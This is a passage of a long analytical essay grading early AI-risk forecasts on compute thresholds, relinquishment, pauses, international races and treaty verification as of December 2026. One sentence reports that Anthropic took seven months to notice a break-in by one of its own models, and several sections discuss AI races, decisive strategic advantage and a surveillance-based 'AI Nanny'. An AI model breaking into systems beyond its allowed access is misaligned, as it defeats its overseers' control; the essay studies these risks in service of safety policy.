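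His point about factories has become stronger since 2003. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and American export law applies to chips made abroad if they depend on American technology. The proposal went somewhat against his politics, since he had opposed TCPA and later described his political instincts as "somewhat libertarian".

Part of his technical reasoning was wrong. He thought a machine couldn't reason about horses until it had linked the word to the sight, sound, smell and touch of a horse, and that making such links would take much faster computers. Language models learned to reason about horses mainly from text. He was still right that a machine would have to learn a great deal, and that this would take far more computing power than AI researchers were using at the time.

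Hibbard reasoned soundly about hardware when choosing the kind of rule, but not when setting its limit, N. He also gave no method for raising N as computers improved. He expected a real breakthrough to take decades, yet supercomputers passed his limit in 2008. The EU avoids this problem by letting the Commission change its threshold.

He was more careful about what could go wrong, and listed three "wild cards":

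- A new technology such as quantum computing might let anyone with $100 million build a machine that did 10^30 operations per second. Nobody has come close. Such a machine would be hundreds of millions of times as fast as the largest AI data centre.
- Goertzel's AI project, Novamente, might reach human level with only 10^11 operations per second, about the speed of a desktop computer in 2008. That hasn't happened, but because models on consumer hardware soon catch up with the leading ones, a compute threshold delays the spread of a dangerous ability more than it prevents it.
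- Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2s and hire brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

The joke about Saddam Hussein points to a real gap in the draft. A million PlayStation 2s could together do about 6×10^15 operations per second, six times N, but each one was far too slow to need a monitor. In 2010 the US Air Force built a supercomputer largely from about 1,700 PlayStation 3s, and it reached roughly half of N. Enforcement faces a similar problem today, because smugglers and foreign data centres can give a government's rivals access to chips that it refuses to sell them.

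Hibbard missed the copying of trained models. His rule covers machines that learn, but the parameters of a released language model normally stay fixed, so a lawyer could argue that the rule doesn't apply to a copy. In the US, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) did restrict exports of the parameters of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced four months later that it wouldn't enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed most of it, including the restriction on parameters.

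| Forecast or recommendation in Hibbard's draft, 2003 | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machine intelligence will first appear in very large computing facilities | Borne out |
| Use computing power to decide which AI to regulate | Partly borne out |
| A limit of 10^15 operations per second will leave ordinary programs alone | Wrong |
| Chips that do 10^12 operations per second will be plenty outside server centres | Wrong |
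| Require human happiness as the only initial goal | Wrong |
| Build monitors into chips to detect unlicensed clusters | Untested |

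## Were they right that AI could not be given up or slowed down?

Hibbard thought a government could control AI by controlling large computers. Most of the circle thought that nobody could stop AI and that trying would make it more dangerous. They worked out this view partly in reply to Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems.

### Joy's case for giving technologies up

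Joy had helped design three families of microprocessors, so he was hard to dismiss as someone who feared machines. After meeting Kurzweil in 1998, he worried that intelligent robots might be near. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were dangerous in a way that bombs are not, because their products can copy themselves. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought small groups could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone, without large facilities. He also thought that any shield against them would come too late or be just as dangerous. He concluded that the remaining option was relinquishment, by which he meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

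Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. The reasoning was that such weapons take great effort to invent but are easy for others to copy. International treaties followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy didn't mention that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The American decision may still have been wise, but the treaty did not stop a government that was determined to build the weapons.

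Joy admitted that checking compliance would be hard, especially when the forbidden work closely resembled legitimate work. Inspectors would have to look inside companies and computer networks. He wanted new protections for trade secrets and an ethical code for scientists that included whistleblowing. He did not say which AI research should stop.

### No "we" to decide

The Extropians answered Joy within weeks. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on their website, called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and proposed ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

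The fullest reply is in Yudkowsky's 2001 design document. Yudkowsky distinguished AI from technologies such as human cloning, which a society can keep rare even if someone, somewhere, uses them. AI was "catalytic", meaning that a single success by anyone would change everything, so a ban would have to work everywhere and permanently. He gave four reasons why it wouldn't:

1. Joy kept writing that "we" must relinquish these technologies, but humanity has no such power of joint decision. If it had, it could more easily end world hunger.
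2. Computers would keep improving until even small groups could build AI. Before believing that anyone could halt progress in computing, he wanted to see them get rid of nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.
3. A ban would drive research out of public view and hand the lead to groups that cared less about safety.
4. People who wanted a ban would be unlikely to plan for its failure, because the idea appealed to a wish to avoid the risk altogether.

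Some people who agreed with Joy wanted a delay rather than a permanent ban. In April 2001 Eugene Leitl wrote on a mailing list, "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky (2001), in *Keeping AI at bay*, replied with illustrative numbers. In his example, going ahead carefully carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Slowing down has a 1% chance of removing the risk, but if it fails, rogue groups build the technology in secret and the risk rises to 60%. The total risk from slowing down is 99% of 60%, or about 59%, nearly three times the risk of going ahead.

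The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the numbers. With the same two risks, slowing down would be better if its chance of success were above two-thirds. It would also be better if going ahead carefully carried a risk above 59%. Yudkowsky had explained why slowing down increased risk, and he told Leitl to explain in at least as much detail why it reduced risk.

### Speeding up the good instead

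Yudkowsky preferred selective support to a ban. He argued that each new supporter would help a little, whereas a ban would achieve nothing until its backers had enough political power to pass it. The Singularity Institute applied this idea by starting its own project, urging other projects to adopt Friendly AI, and spreading the theory behind it.

The plan also depended on the order in which technologies arrived. Yudkowsky thought AI should come before nanotechnology, because a Friendly AI would help people survive nanotechnology more than mastering nanotechnology would help them survive AI. He expected that making an AI Friendly would take less than a tenth of the programming needed for the rest of the AI, so a careful project would lose little speed.

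Bostrom generalized the idea in his 2002 paper on existential risks, under the name "differential technological development". He argued that even if people can't prevent a technology, they may still be able to change when it arrives. They should delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the others. For example, vaccines should come before new biological weapons. Unlike selective support, his principle includes slowing dangerous technologies down.

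Yudkowsky did accept one kind of slowing. His design included a "controlled ascent", in which the AI would pause its own improvement and call its programmers if it made too many changes without supervision. He suggested a limit of 50,000 improvements. But the pause had to be short compared with the gaps between competing projects, or a careless project would overtake his.

### Which premises held?

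No state has given up advanced AI, as Yudkowsky predicted, although hardly anyone in the circle had predicted otherwise. The test he proposed involving nuclear weapons has not been met either, since nine countries have them.

His reasons were less accurate. He assumed that stopping AI meant stopping computers, and that the only alternative to a worldwide ban was to let everyone proceed. He did not consider making a few large developers train their models more slowly while everyone else kept buying faster computers. This is possible because training a leading model takes an enormous data centre. It doesn't require everyone to cooperate forever, and even partial success gains some time, though perhaps not much, given how soon models on consumer hardware catch up.

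Bostrom made a more careful claim in 2002, that a watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult, at least for technologies that don't rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants. AI turned out to rely on very large plants, so it falls outside the cases where he was most confident.

Like Yudkowsky, Joy mistakenly assumed that small groups could build dangerous AI without large facilities. That would make relinquishment more urgent but also much harder to enforce. Small groups can't yet build the leading models, so his proposal is more practical than he had reason to think. But his warning that ideas, unlike uranium, "can be freely copied" applies well to open-weight models. Once a company has trained and released one, individuals can misuse it without a data centre.

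One reason for hurrying AI was that dangerous nanotechnology might otherwise arrive first. Joy thought the breakthrough in nanotechnology was quite likely within 20 years, but it never came, so delaying AI would not have had that effect.

By 2010 the Singularity Institute had a better argument. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argued that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the competitive advantages it offered. This argument doesn't depend on lone programmers, and it fits the present industry much better.

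### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky gradually came to support a halt. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he described realising that his plan to build AI could have been fatal, and that he had to say "I'm not ready." In the comments, Shane Legg, the future co-founder of DeepMind, objected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a project that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win. Yudkowsky answered that AGI researchers kept warning him that someone else would win, while ignoring basic problems that he thought would be fatal. He advised not thinking about rivals.

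Shulman, another commenter, accepted that cutting precautions to beat someone more reckless is sometimes justified, but he warned that the argument goes wrong when people use it in a biased way.

In 2008 Yudkowsky was still talking about what his own project should do. By March 2023 he wanted everyone to stop. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In an essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky explained that he hadn't signed it because it asked for too little. He gave these reasons:

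- Nobody knew how to make an AI care about people, and nobody could read its goals from its network.
- Researchers normally learn from failed attempts, but the first failure with a superintelligence would kill everyone.
- Work on safety was decades behind work on capabilities.

He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his plan, governments would track every AI chip sold and lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improved. He said they should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

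His 2025 book with Soares also argues that training doesn't ensure that an AI will have the goals its developers intended. It compares training with evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food, yet people went on to invent sweeteners without calories. The book suggests that nobody should have more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. That limit is roughly eight times Hibbard's from 2003. Running at full speed, eight such chips would take about 40 years to reach the EU's training threshold. The book also proposes a ban on publishing research on more efficient AI methods.

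The change is less contradictory than it looks. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought a careful team could probably build superintelligence safely, so it mattered greatly who built it first. By 2023 he thought that a superintelligence built by anyone with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If the risk of going ahead is 95%, slowing down is the better choice even in his old example, where the attempt has a 1% chance of success and failure leaves a 60% risk. If the risk after a failed attempt is also 95%, trying still doesn't increase the danger.

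He also answers his old objection about "we". Governments don't have to share values or trust each other if each believes it would die too. But few governments believe that, and people who put the risk at 10% or 20% still have to consider who would lead after a failed halt. The falling limit and the ban on publishing research reflect his old concern about cheap computing.

### How much slowing has there been?

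No leading developer paused in response to the 2023 letter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because nobody could have used the time well. He argues that models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is close to Yudkowsky's view in 2001 that waiting wouldn't make Friendliness easier. But governments could have used a pause to write rules, which doesn't require studying an advanced model.

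Companies did make conditional promises to pause. The first version of Anthropic's safety framework committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is Yudkowsky's third reason from 2001, applied to a company's own decision. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, and kept some commitments that apply if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

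Many people in the industry want it to be possible to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three developers. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. In September, Amodei also called for slower progress because he was worried about AI speeding up its own development and about the attack on Hugging Face. He now thought one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, because current models had become good enough to learn from.

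On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's parameters, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is almost exactly the short pause that Yudkowsky's document allowed.

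Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei proposes that a law require 60 to 90 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the effects that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated with its model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

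| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research (Lifland) |

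The six-week delay has so little effect because the rest of the company's research continues. Waiting periods have more effect because they apply to each new AI model, although researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. Both sets of results come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

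Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. The comparison is a little unfair to the six-week delay, whose main purpose was to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic achieves that, the delay was worth more than two or three days. But six weeks is far less than the year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference.

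According to Lifland, Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. That is somewhat at odds with the February policy's warning that stopping alone could make the world less safe.

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that people who wanted to stop AI would be very unlikely to plan for failure. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, but he also has a plan in case that fails. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing, and try to slow China down.

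| Forecast | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joy, 2000: small groups will be able to misuse AI without large facilities | Partly borne out |
| Joy, 2000: machines that assemble things atom by atom are likely within 20 years | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: humanity will not agree to give up AI | Borne out |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: a ban would hand the lead to less careful groups | Untested |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: people who want a ban will not plan for its failure | Wrong |

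### Did backing careful projects make AI safer?

Selective support, unlike relinquishment, has been tried for a long time, and its supporters can point to changes across the industry. In a review of its own framework, Anthropic (2026) credits it with encouraging competitors to adopt similar ones and helping to shape the laws that now require them. The company stands to benefit from this account, but GovAI also describes such frameworks as a foundation for those laws. On a smaller scale, Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

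Anthropic also admits that part of its plan failed. It had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. The tests proved too ambiguous to persuade them, and the company found that governments acted slowly.

The case that selective support mostly produced competition is also strong. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, which by then owned DeepMind, and some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic. Each group thought it would be more careful than the last, and each added a competitor. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by interesting people in it and helping DeepMind get funding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the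 Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also pushes others to race to superintelligence, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

Both effects are real, and their relative size depends on what would have happened otherwise. People outside the Singularity Institute's circle developed AlexNet and the transformer, and Google had the money to build large models. Powerful AI would probably have arrived anyway, perhaps some years later and with fewer leading companies. It is much less certain whether those companies would have published safety frameworks or let critics inspect their models.

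Selective support was also supposed to speed up safe AI relative to other AI, which is difficult when both use the same methods. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, helped develop training on human judgements to make AI do what people want. OpenAI then used this training to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success set off the present race. Bostrom's principle has the same difficulty, because it requires people to know in advance which technologies will protect them.

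Selective support is therefore partly borne out. It put people who worry about superintelligence in charge of some of the leading projects and gave them influence over the rest. But METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities, so that low risk is poor evidence that safety has gained on capability. Bostrom's principle also holds up only in part, because people can influence the order in which technologies are developed but have trouble telling the protective ones from the dangerous ones. For most of this period, people who followed either idea put far more effort into building AI carefully than into slowing anyone down.

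## Did they foresee an international race and the obstacles to a treaty?

Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first. The philosopher David Chalmers reported a similar argument in 2010, after discussing the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Chalmers says they thought the American military would not try to prevent such AI, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. He thought an arms race might follow, since by this reasoning the US government would see Chinese AI as far more dangerous than American AI.

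Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, expected China and Russia to treat an American halt as "a fantastic economic and political opportunity". In 2013, Tomasik called a race between the United States and China a reasonable possibility. He also worried that writing about a race might alert governments and start it early, but decided the risk was small, partly because popular films had already made powerful AI familiar.

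Officials now reason much as Chalmers expected. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The forecast deserves moderate credit. The United States and China were already rivals in 2010, but many people in the circle worried more about rogue states and lone programmers.

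### How AI differs from the bomb

Some believers in an intelligence explosion argued that regulation would fail because countries would compete, and compared it to the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, examined how far the comparison holds. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong took it further in an extended abstract for a book on the singularity. (Stuart Armstrong later joined the Future of Humanity Institute.)

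They did not expect robot weapons to upset the balance of power, because a country with slightly worse drones could still use nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They worried more that AI would speed up all military research. Suppose one country is six months ahead of its rival when AI starts doing research. If AI doubles the pace, the leader makes a year of ordinary progress in those six months. If AI makes research 20 times as fast, the leader makes ten years of progress and might be able to disarm the rival safely.

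The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so a lead of months or years was plausible. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project and British scientists' work on it probably shortened two of those gaps. The best Chinese AI models are some months behind the American ones. Whether that lead is decisive depends on the speed of takeoff, which nobody knows yet.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) covers the same dangers in separate papers for the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power. Nobody could rehearse such a complicated attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. These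 are good reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive, but war may still break out. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects its rival to disarm it might attack first.

Shulman and Armstrong also saw a difference in how dangerous development itself could be. Nuclear weapons have mostly been dangerous because someone might use them. Manhattan Project scientists did wonder whether a test could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their informal calculations made this look extremely unlikely. They did a formal study only after the first tests, when it was too late to help. So history doesn't show whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a substantial risk of killing everyone.

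An AI accident could kill people everywhere, while most of the military benefit would go to the winner of the race, so each country has a reason to take more risk than is good for the world. The countries least worried about the danger, or most careless, would also be the most likely to lead. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder, because AI has enormous peaceful benefits and research on it needs only skilled people and computers, which are hard to inspect. A country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might also become too powerful to punish.

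The forecasts were almost entirely about states. A reader who commented on the abstract asked whether a corporate arms race also deserved consideration, and gave IBM as an example. So far companies have done most of the racing, though they face the same incentives as states.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this reasoning into a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

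1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.
4. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

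The letter *e* stands for enmity, which is 0 if the teams don't care who wins and 1 if each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the stronger team takes full precautions, it scores 0.4. The weaker team can then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, and it would rather have a 70% chance of success than let its rival win. To be secure, the stronger team has to cut its own safety to 0.3, the gap between the two capabilities, so that the weaker team can't overtake it even with no precautions. The stronger team then wins, with a 70% risk of disaster.

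If enmity is only 0.5, the stronger team can keep its safety at 0.6, which lowers the risk of disaster to 40%. The weaker team could win only by accepting a chance of success just under 30%. It does slightly better by letting its rival win, which is worth half of 60%, or 30%, to it.

These results are for one particular gap. The paper's formulas give the average risk over all possible capabilities. With *μ* at 2, so that skill can make up to twice as much difference as precautions, they give:

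| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer and usually makes it more dangerous. Adding teams also makes it more dangerous in most cases. More surprisingly, information can increase the danger too. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, has less reason to cut precautions. If it learns that it is weak, it may cut them to have any chance of winning, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind may cut them to stay ahead.

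Learning about other teams sometimes lowers the risk, though. With two teams, and enmity and *μ* both at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each also knows the other's. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak.

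The percentages describe an imaginary race and are not estimates for a real one. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that a real laboratory can change its safety effort during the race, and might increase it greatly if its leaders came to believe that their work could kill everyone. The model also has no government that could punish carelessness, and unlike real companies, its teams don't sell weaker AI along the way.

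The model still helps show which conditions matter. AI companies publish test scores and sell their AI systems to each other's staff, so they know a lot about each other's capabilities, as in the last column of the table. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, argues that a fast and open race could make countries safer by reducing misjudgments about their rivals. Her argument is compatible with the model because hers is about war and the model is about accidents. A government that reveals its progress might reassure a nervous rival and also encourage it to cut corners on safety.

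### What does safety cost?

In the model, precautions slow a team down. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected this effect to be small, because he thought making an AI Friendly would take less than a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the work. He thought a careless project's gain in speed would probably matter less than differences in funding or researchers' intelligence. In the model's terms, he expected *μ* to be high.

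He was right that funding would matter a lot. Some safety work, such as training on human judgements, even improves a product. The estimates for Anthropic's six-week delay suggest that modest delays are cheap too.

But companies behave as if safety were expensive. OpenAI reportedly never gave its superintelligence team the computing power it had promised, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other companies did not. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser who contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition is already making companies cut corners on safety and security.

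The longest delay could come from work that nobody knows how to finish, for which Amodei would like an extra year or two. A company with a three-month lead that took an extra year by itself would end up nine months behind. The precautions that companies have taken so far have probably slowed them little, but the ones Amodei considers most valuable would delay a company by longer than any company's lead.

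Yudkowsky's figure of a tenth is untested, since nobody has made a superintelligence safe and measured the effort it took. He later lost confidence in the theory of Friendliness behind it. Companies may well spend less than a tenth of their effort on safety, but that doesn't mean a tenth is enough.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel thought that people could not stop technological progress and that nobody knew how to build a Friendly superintelligence. He therefore proposed an "AI Nanny", a weaker AI that would hold back the intelligence explosion while people worked out how to make it go well. It would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control a huge number of robots.

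*Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) describes an AI Nanny that programmers would give explicit goals. It would have to block technologies that threatened its work, help to end disease and scarcity, and avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose. It would be strongly inclined not to change its goals or rapidly increase its own intelligence. It would hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admitted was arbitrary. He also considered a version that would hold back an intelligence explosion forever.

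He described himself as a rebel who hated bosses, so the proposal went against his inclinations. He listed five premises for it.

| Goertzel's premise | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology | Untested |
| Small groups will be able to do more damage with fewer resources | Partly borne out |
| People will be less and less able to monitor dangerous technology | Partly borne out |
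| A Nanny is much easier to build than a safe superintelligence | Untested |
| A permanent or very long halt to new technology is undesirable | A value judgement, so not graded |

No major government has tried to halt AI, so nobody knows whether one could. The premise about small groups is partly right because criminals use AI in cyberattacks, but a small group still can't train a leading model. The evidence on monitoring is also mixed. Anthropic took seven months to notice a break-in by one of its own models, but outsiders can easily find the data centres where companies train leading models.

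The plan depends most on the fourth premise. According to *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel's answer relied on the kind of AI he was trying to build, in which programmers write the goals explicitly. He acknowledged that the job might be harder with an AI that imitated the brain and that its designers barely understood. Deep learning resembles that harder case, because developers can train a network to behave as if it had certain goals but can't simply write them in.

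The proposal also doesn't avoid an international race. Goertzel accepted that either one group would have to impose a Nanny on everyone else, or powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely. In the first case, countries would race to build the Nanny. In the second, governments that trusted each other enough to put one AI in charge of the world could probably agree on a treaty, which would be easier to correct if it went wrong.

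### What governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China have started talking about AI, but they have not agreed to limit its development. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called the planned talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI under Trump's administration. After Xi visited Washington in September, the governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

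Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved". This seems to go further than Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The word "involved" covers both a person who approves an AI's list of targets in a few seconds and one who spends a day checking it.

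Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen was friendly, but the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The US had tightened its chip controls that week. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators had claimed in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. They also expected that further restrictions would make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

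A UN conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human control, ended two days after the Shenzhen meeting. Governments had been discussing such weapons there since 2014. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) says the US, Russia and Israel were opposed. The conference agreed to develop rules within two years but left open whether they would be binding.

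McGinnis predicted in 2010 that a global agreement on AI weapons would face the same "insuperable obstacles" as nuclear disarmament, because such weapons bring power and prestige and no international institution could verify a ban. Powerful military states have indeed been the main obstacle. But "insuperable" is too strong, since talks continue and countries have banned biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers.

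The Shenzhen understanding and the Geneva talks concern the use of AI in war. Shulman and Armstrong worried less about that than about an accident during development or one country using AI to race ahead in every other technology. Of the agreements made in 2026, only the incident channel deals with accidents, and it doesn't require anyone to prevent them.

### Could anyone verify a treaty?

Shulman and Armstrong thought verifying a treaty would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of researchers and computers throughout every country that joined. They contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large, specialised equipment. But training a leading model now takes large, specialised equipment too. Repeating Grok 4's training run in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100 chips running at a realistic 40% of their top speed. The chips and their cooling would draw more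 than 200 megawatts, roughly as much as 190,000 American homes. Inspectors could look for the data centres by satellite, check electricity supplies and count chips as they left the few factories that make the most advanced ones.

It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, because a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed. Inspectors would have to see so much that they could learn a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would make military AI recognisable through measures such as distinct hardware or watermarks that inspectors could check.

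How serious this problem is depends on the treaty. If it limited how many chips a country could have, inspectors would mainly need to find and count them. If it allowed large data centres but restricted training, inspectors would also need to know what the chips were running.

Experience with nuclear inspections is fairly encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found no known major failures in the stronger inspection systems, which detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker safeguards, especially before the 1990s, focused on sites that governments had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones, but all of those secret weapons programmes were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. Inspectors under an AI treaty would therefore need to search for undeclared data centres as well as visit declared ones. They might also have less time than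 nuclear inspectors, since a cheating country could become too powerful to punish.

Several developments could make verification harder again:

- **Better algorithms.** Roodman's figures imply that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls almost ninefold a year. At that rate, the 160,000 chips for a model like Grok 4 would become about 18,000 after one year, 2,000 after two and 220 after three.
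- **Scattered training.** Developers could divide a training run among many small sites. They would lose some efficiency, but each building would attract less attention.
- **Separate chip industries.** Bessent said China had ordered few of the American chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own industry. Foreign inspectors could not easily count chips from Chinese factories without China's cooperation.
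- **A different kind of AI.** If Byrnes is right that superintelligence could run on about one gaming chip, inspectors would have to watch individual researchers, much as Shulman and Armstrong feared.

Better algorithms are the most predictable of these problems. A treaty could respond by lowering its limit each year, but inspectors would eventually have to look for computers that fit in an ordinary office. A halt to large training runs might slow the improvement in algorithms, because researchers often need such runs to learn which methods work. A treaty is easier to verify now, while training requires large data centres, than it may be in a few years, which is a reason to negotiate soon.

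| Forecast | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001: making AI Friendly will take under a tenth of the effort of the rest | Untested |
| Chalmers, 2010: fear of Chinese AI may lead to an arms race | Borne out |
| McGinnis, 2010: an agreement on AI weapons will face insuperable obstacles | Partly borne out |
| Shulman and Armstrong, 2011: a small lead in AI could become decisive | Untested |
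| Shulman and Armstrong, 2011: competition will lead developers to trade safety for speed | Partly borne out |
| Shulman and Armstrong, 2011: verification will be harder than for nuclear weapons | Untested |
| Goertzel, 2011: China and Russia would exploit an American halt | Untested |

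## Which ways of reasoning held up?

Shulman and Armstrong reasoned about AI treaties from the history of nuclear weapons. Others in the circle forecast in different ways, and six methods account for most of what they got right and wrong:

- Extending a measured trend. Moravec took the falling price of computing and worked out when a machine as fast as a brain would be cheap.
- Applying tested economics. Hanson expected AI designs to converge because most new technologies do.
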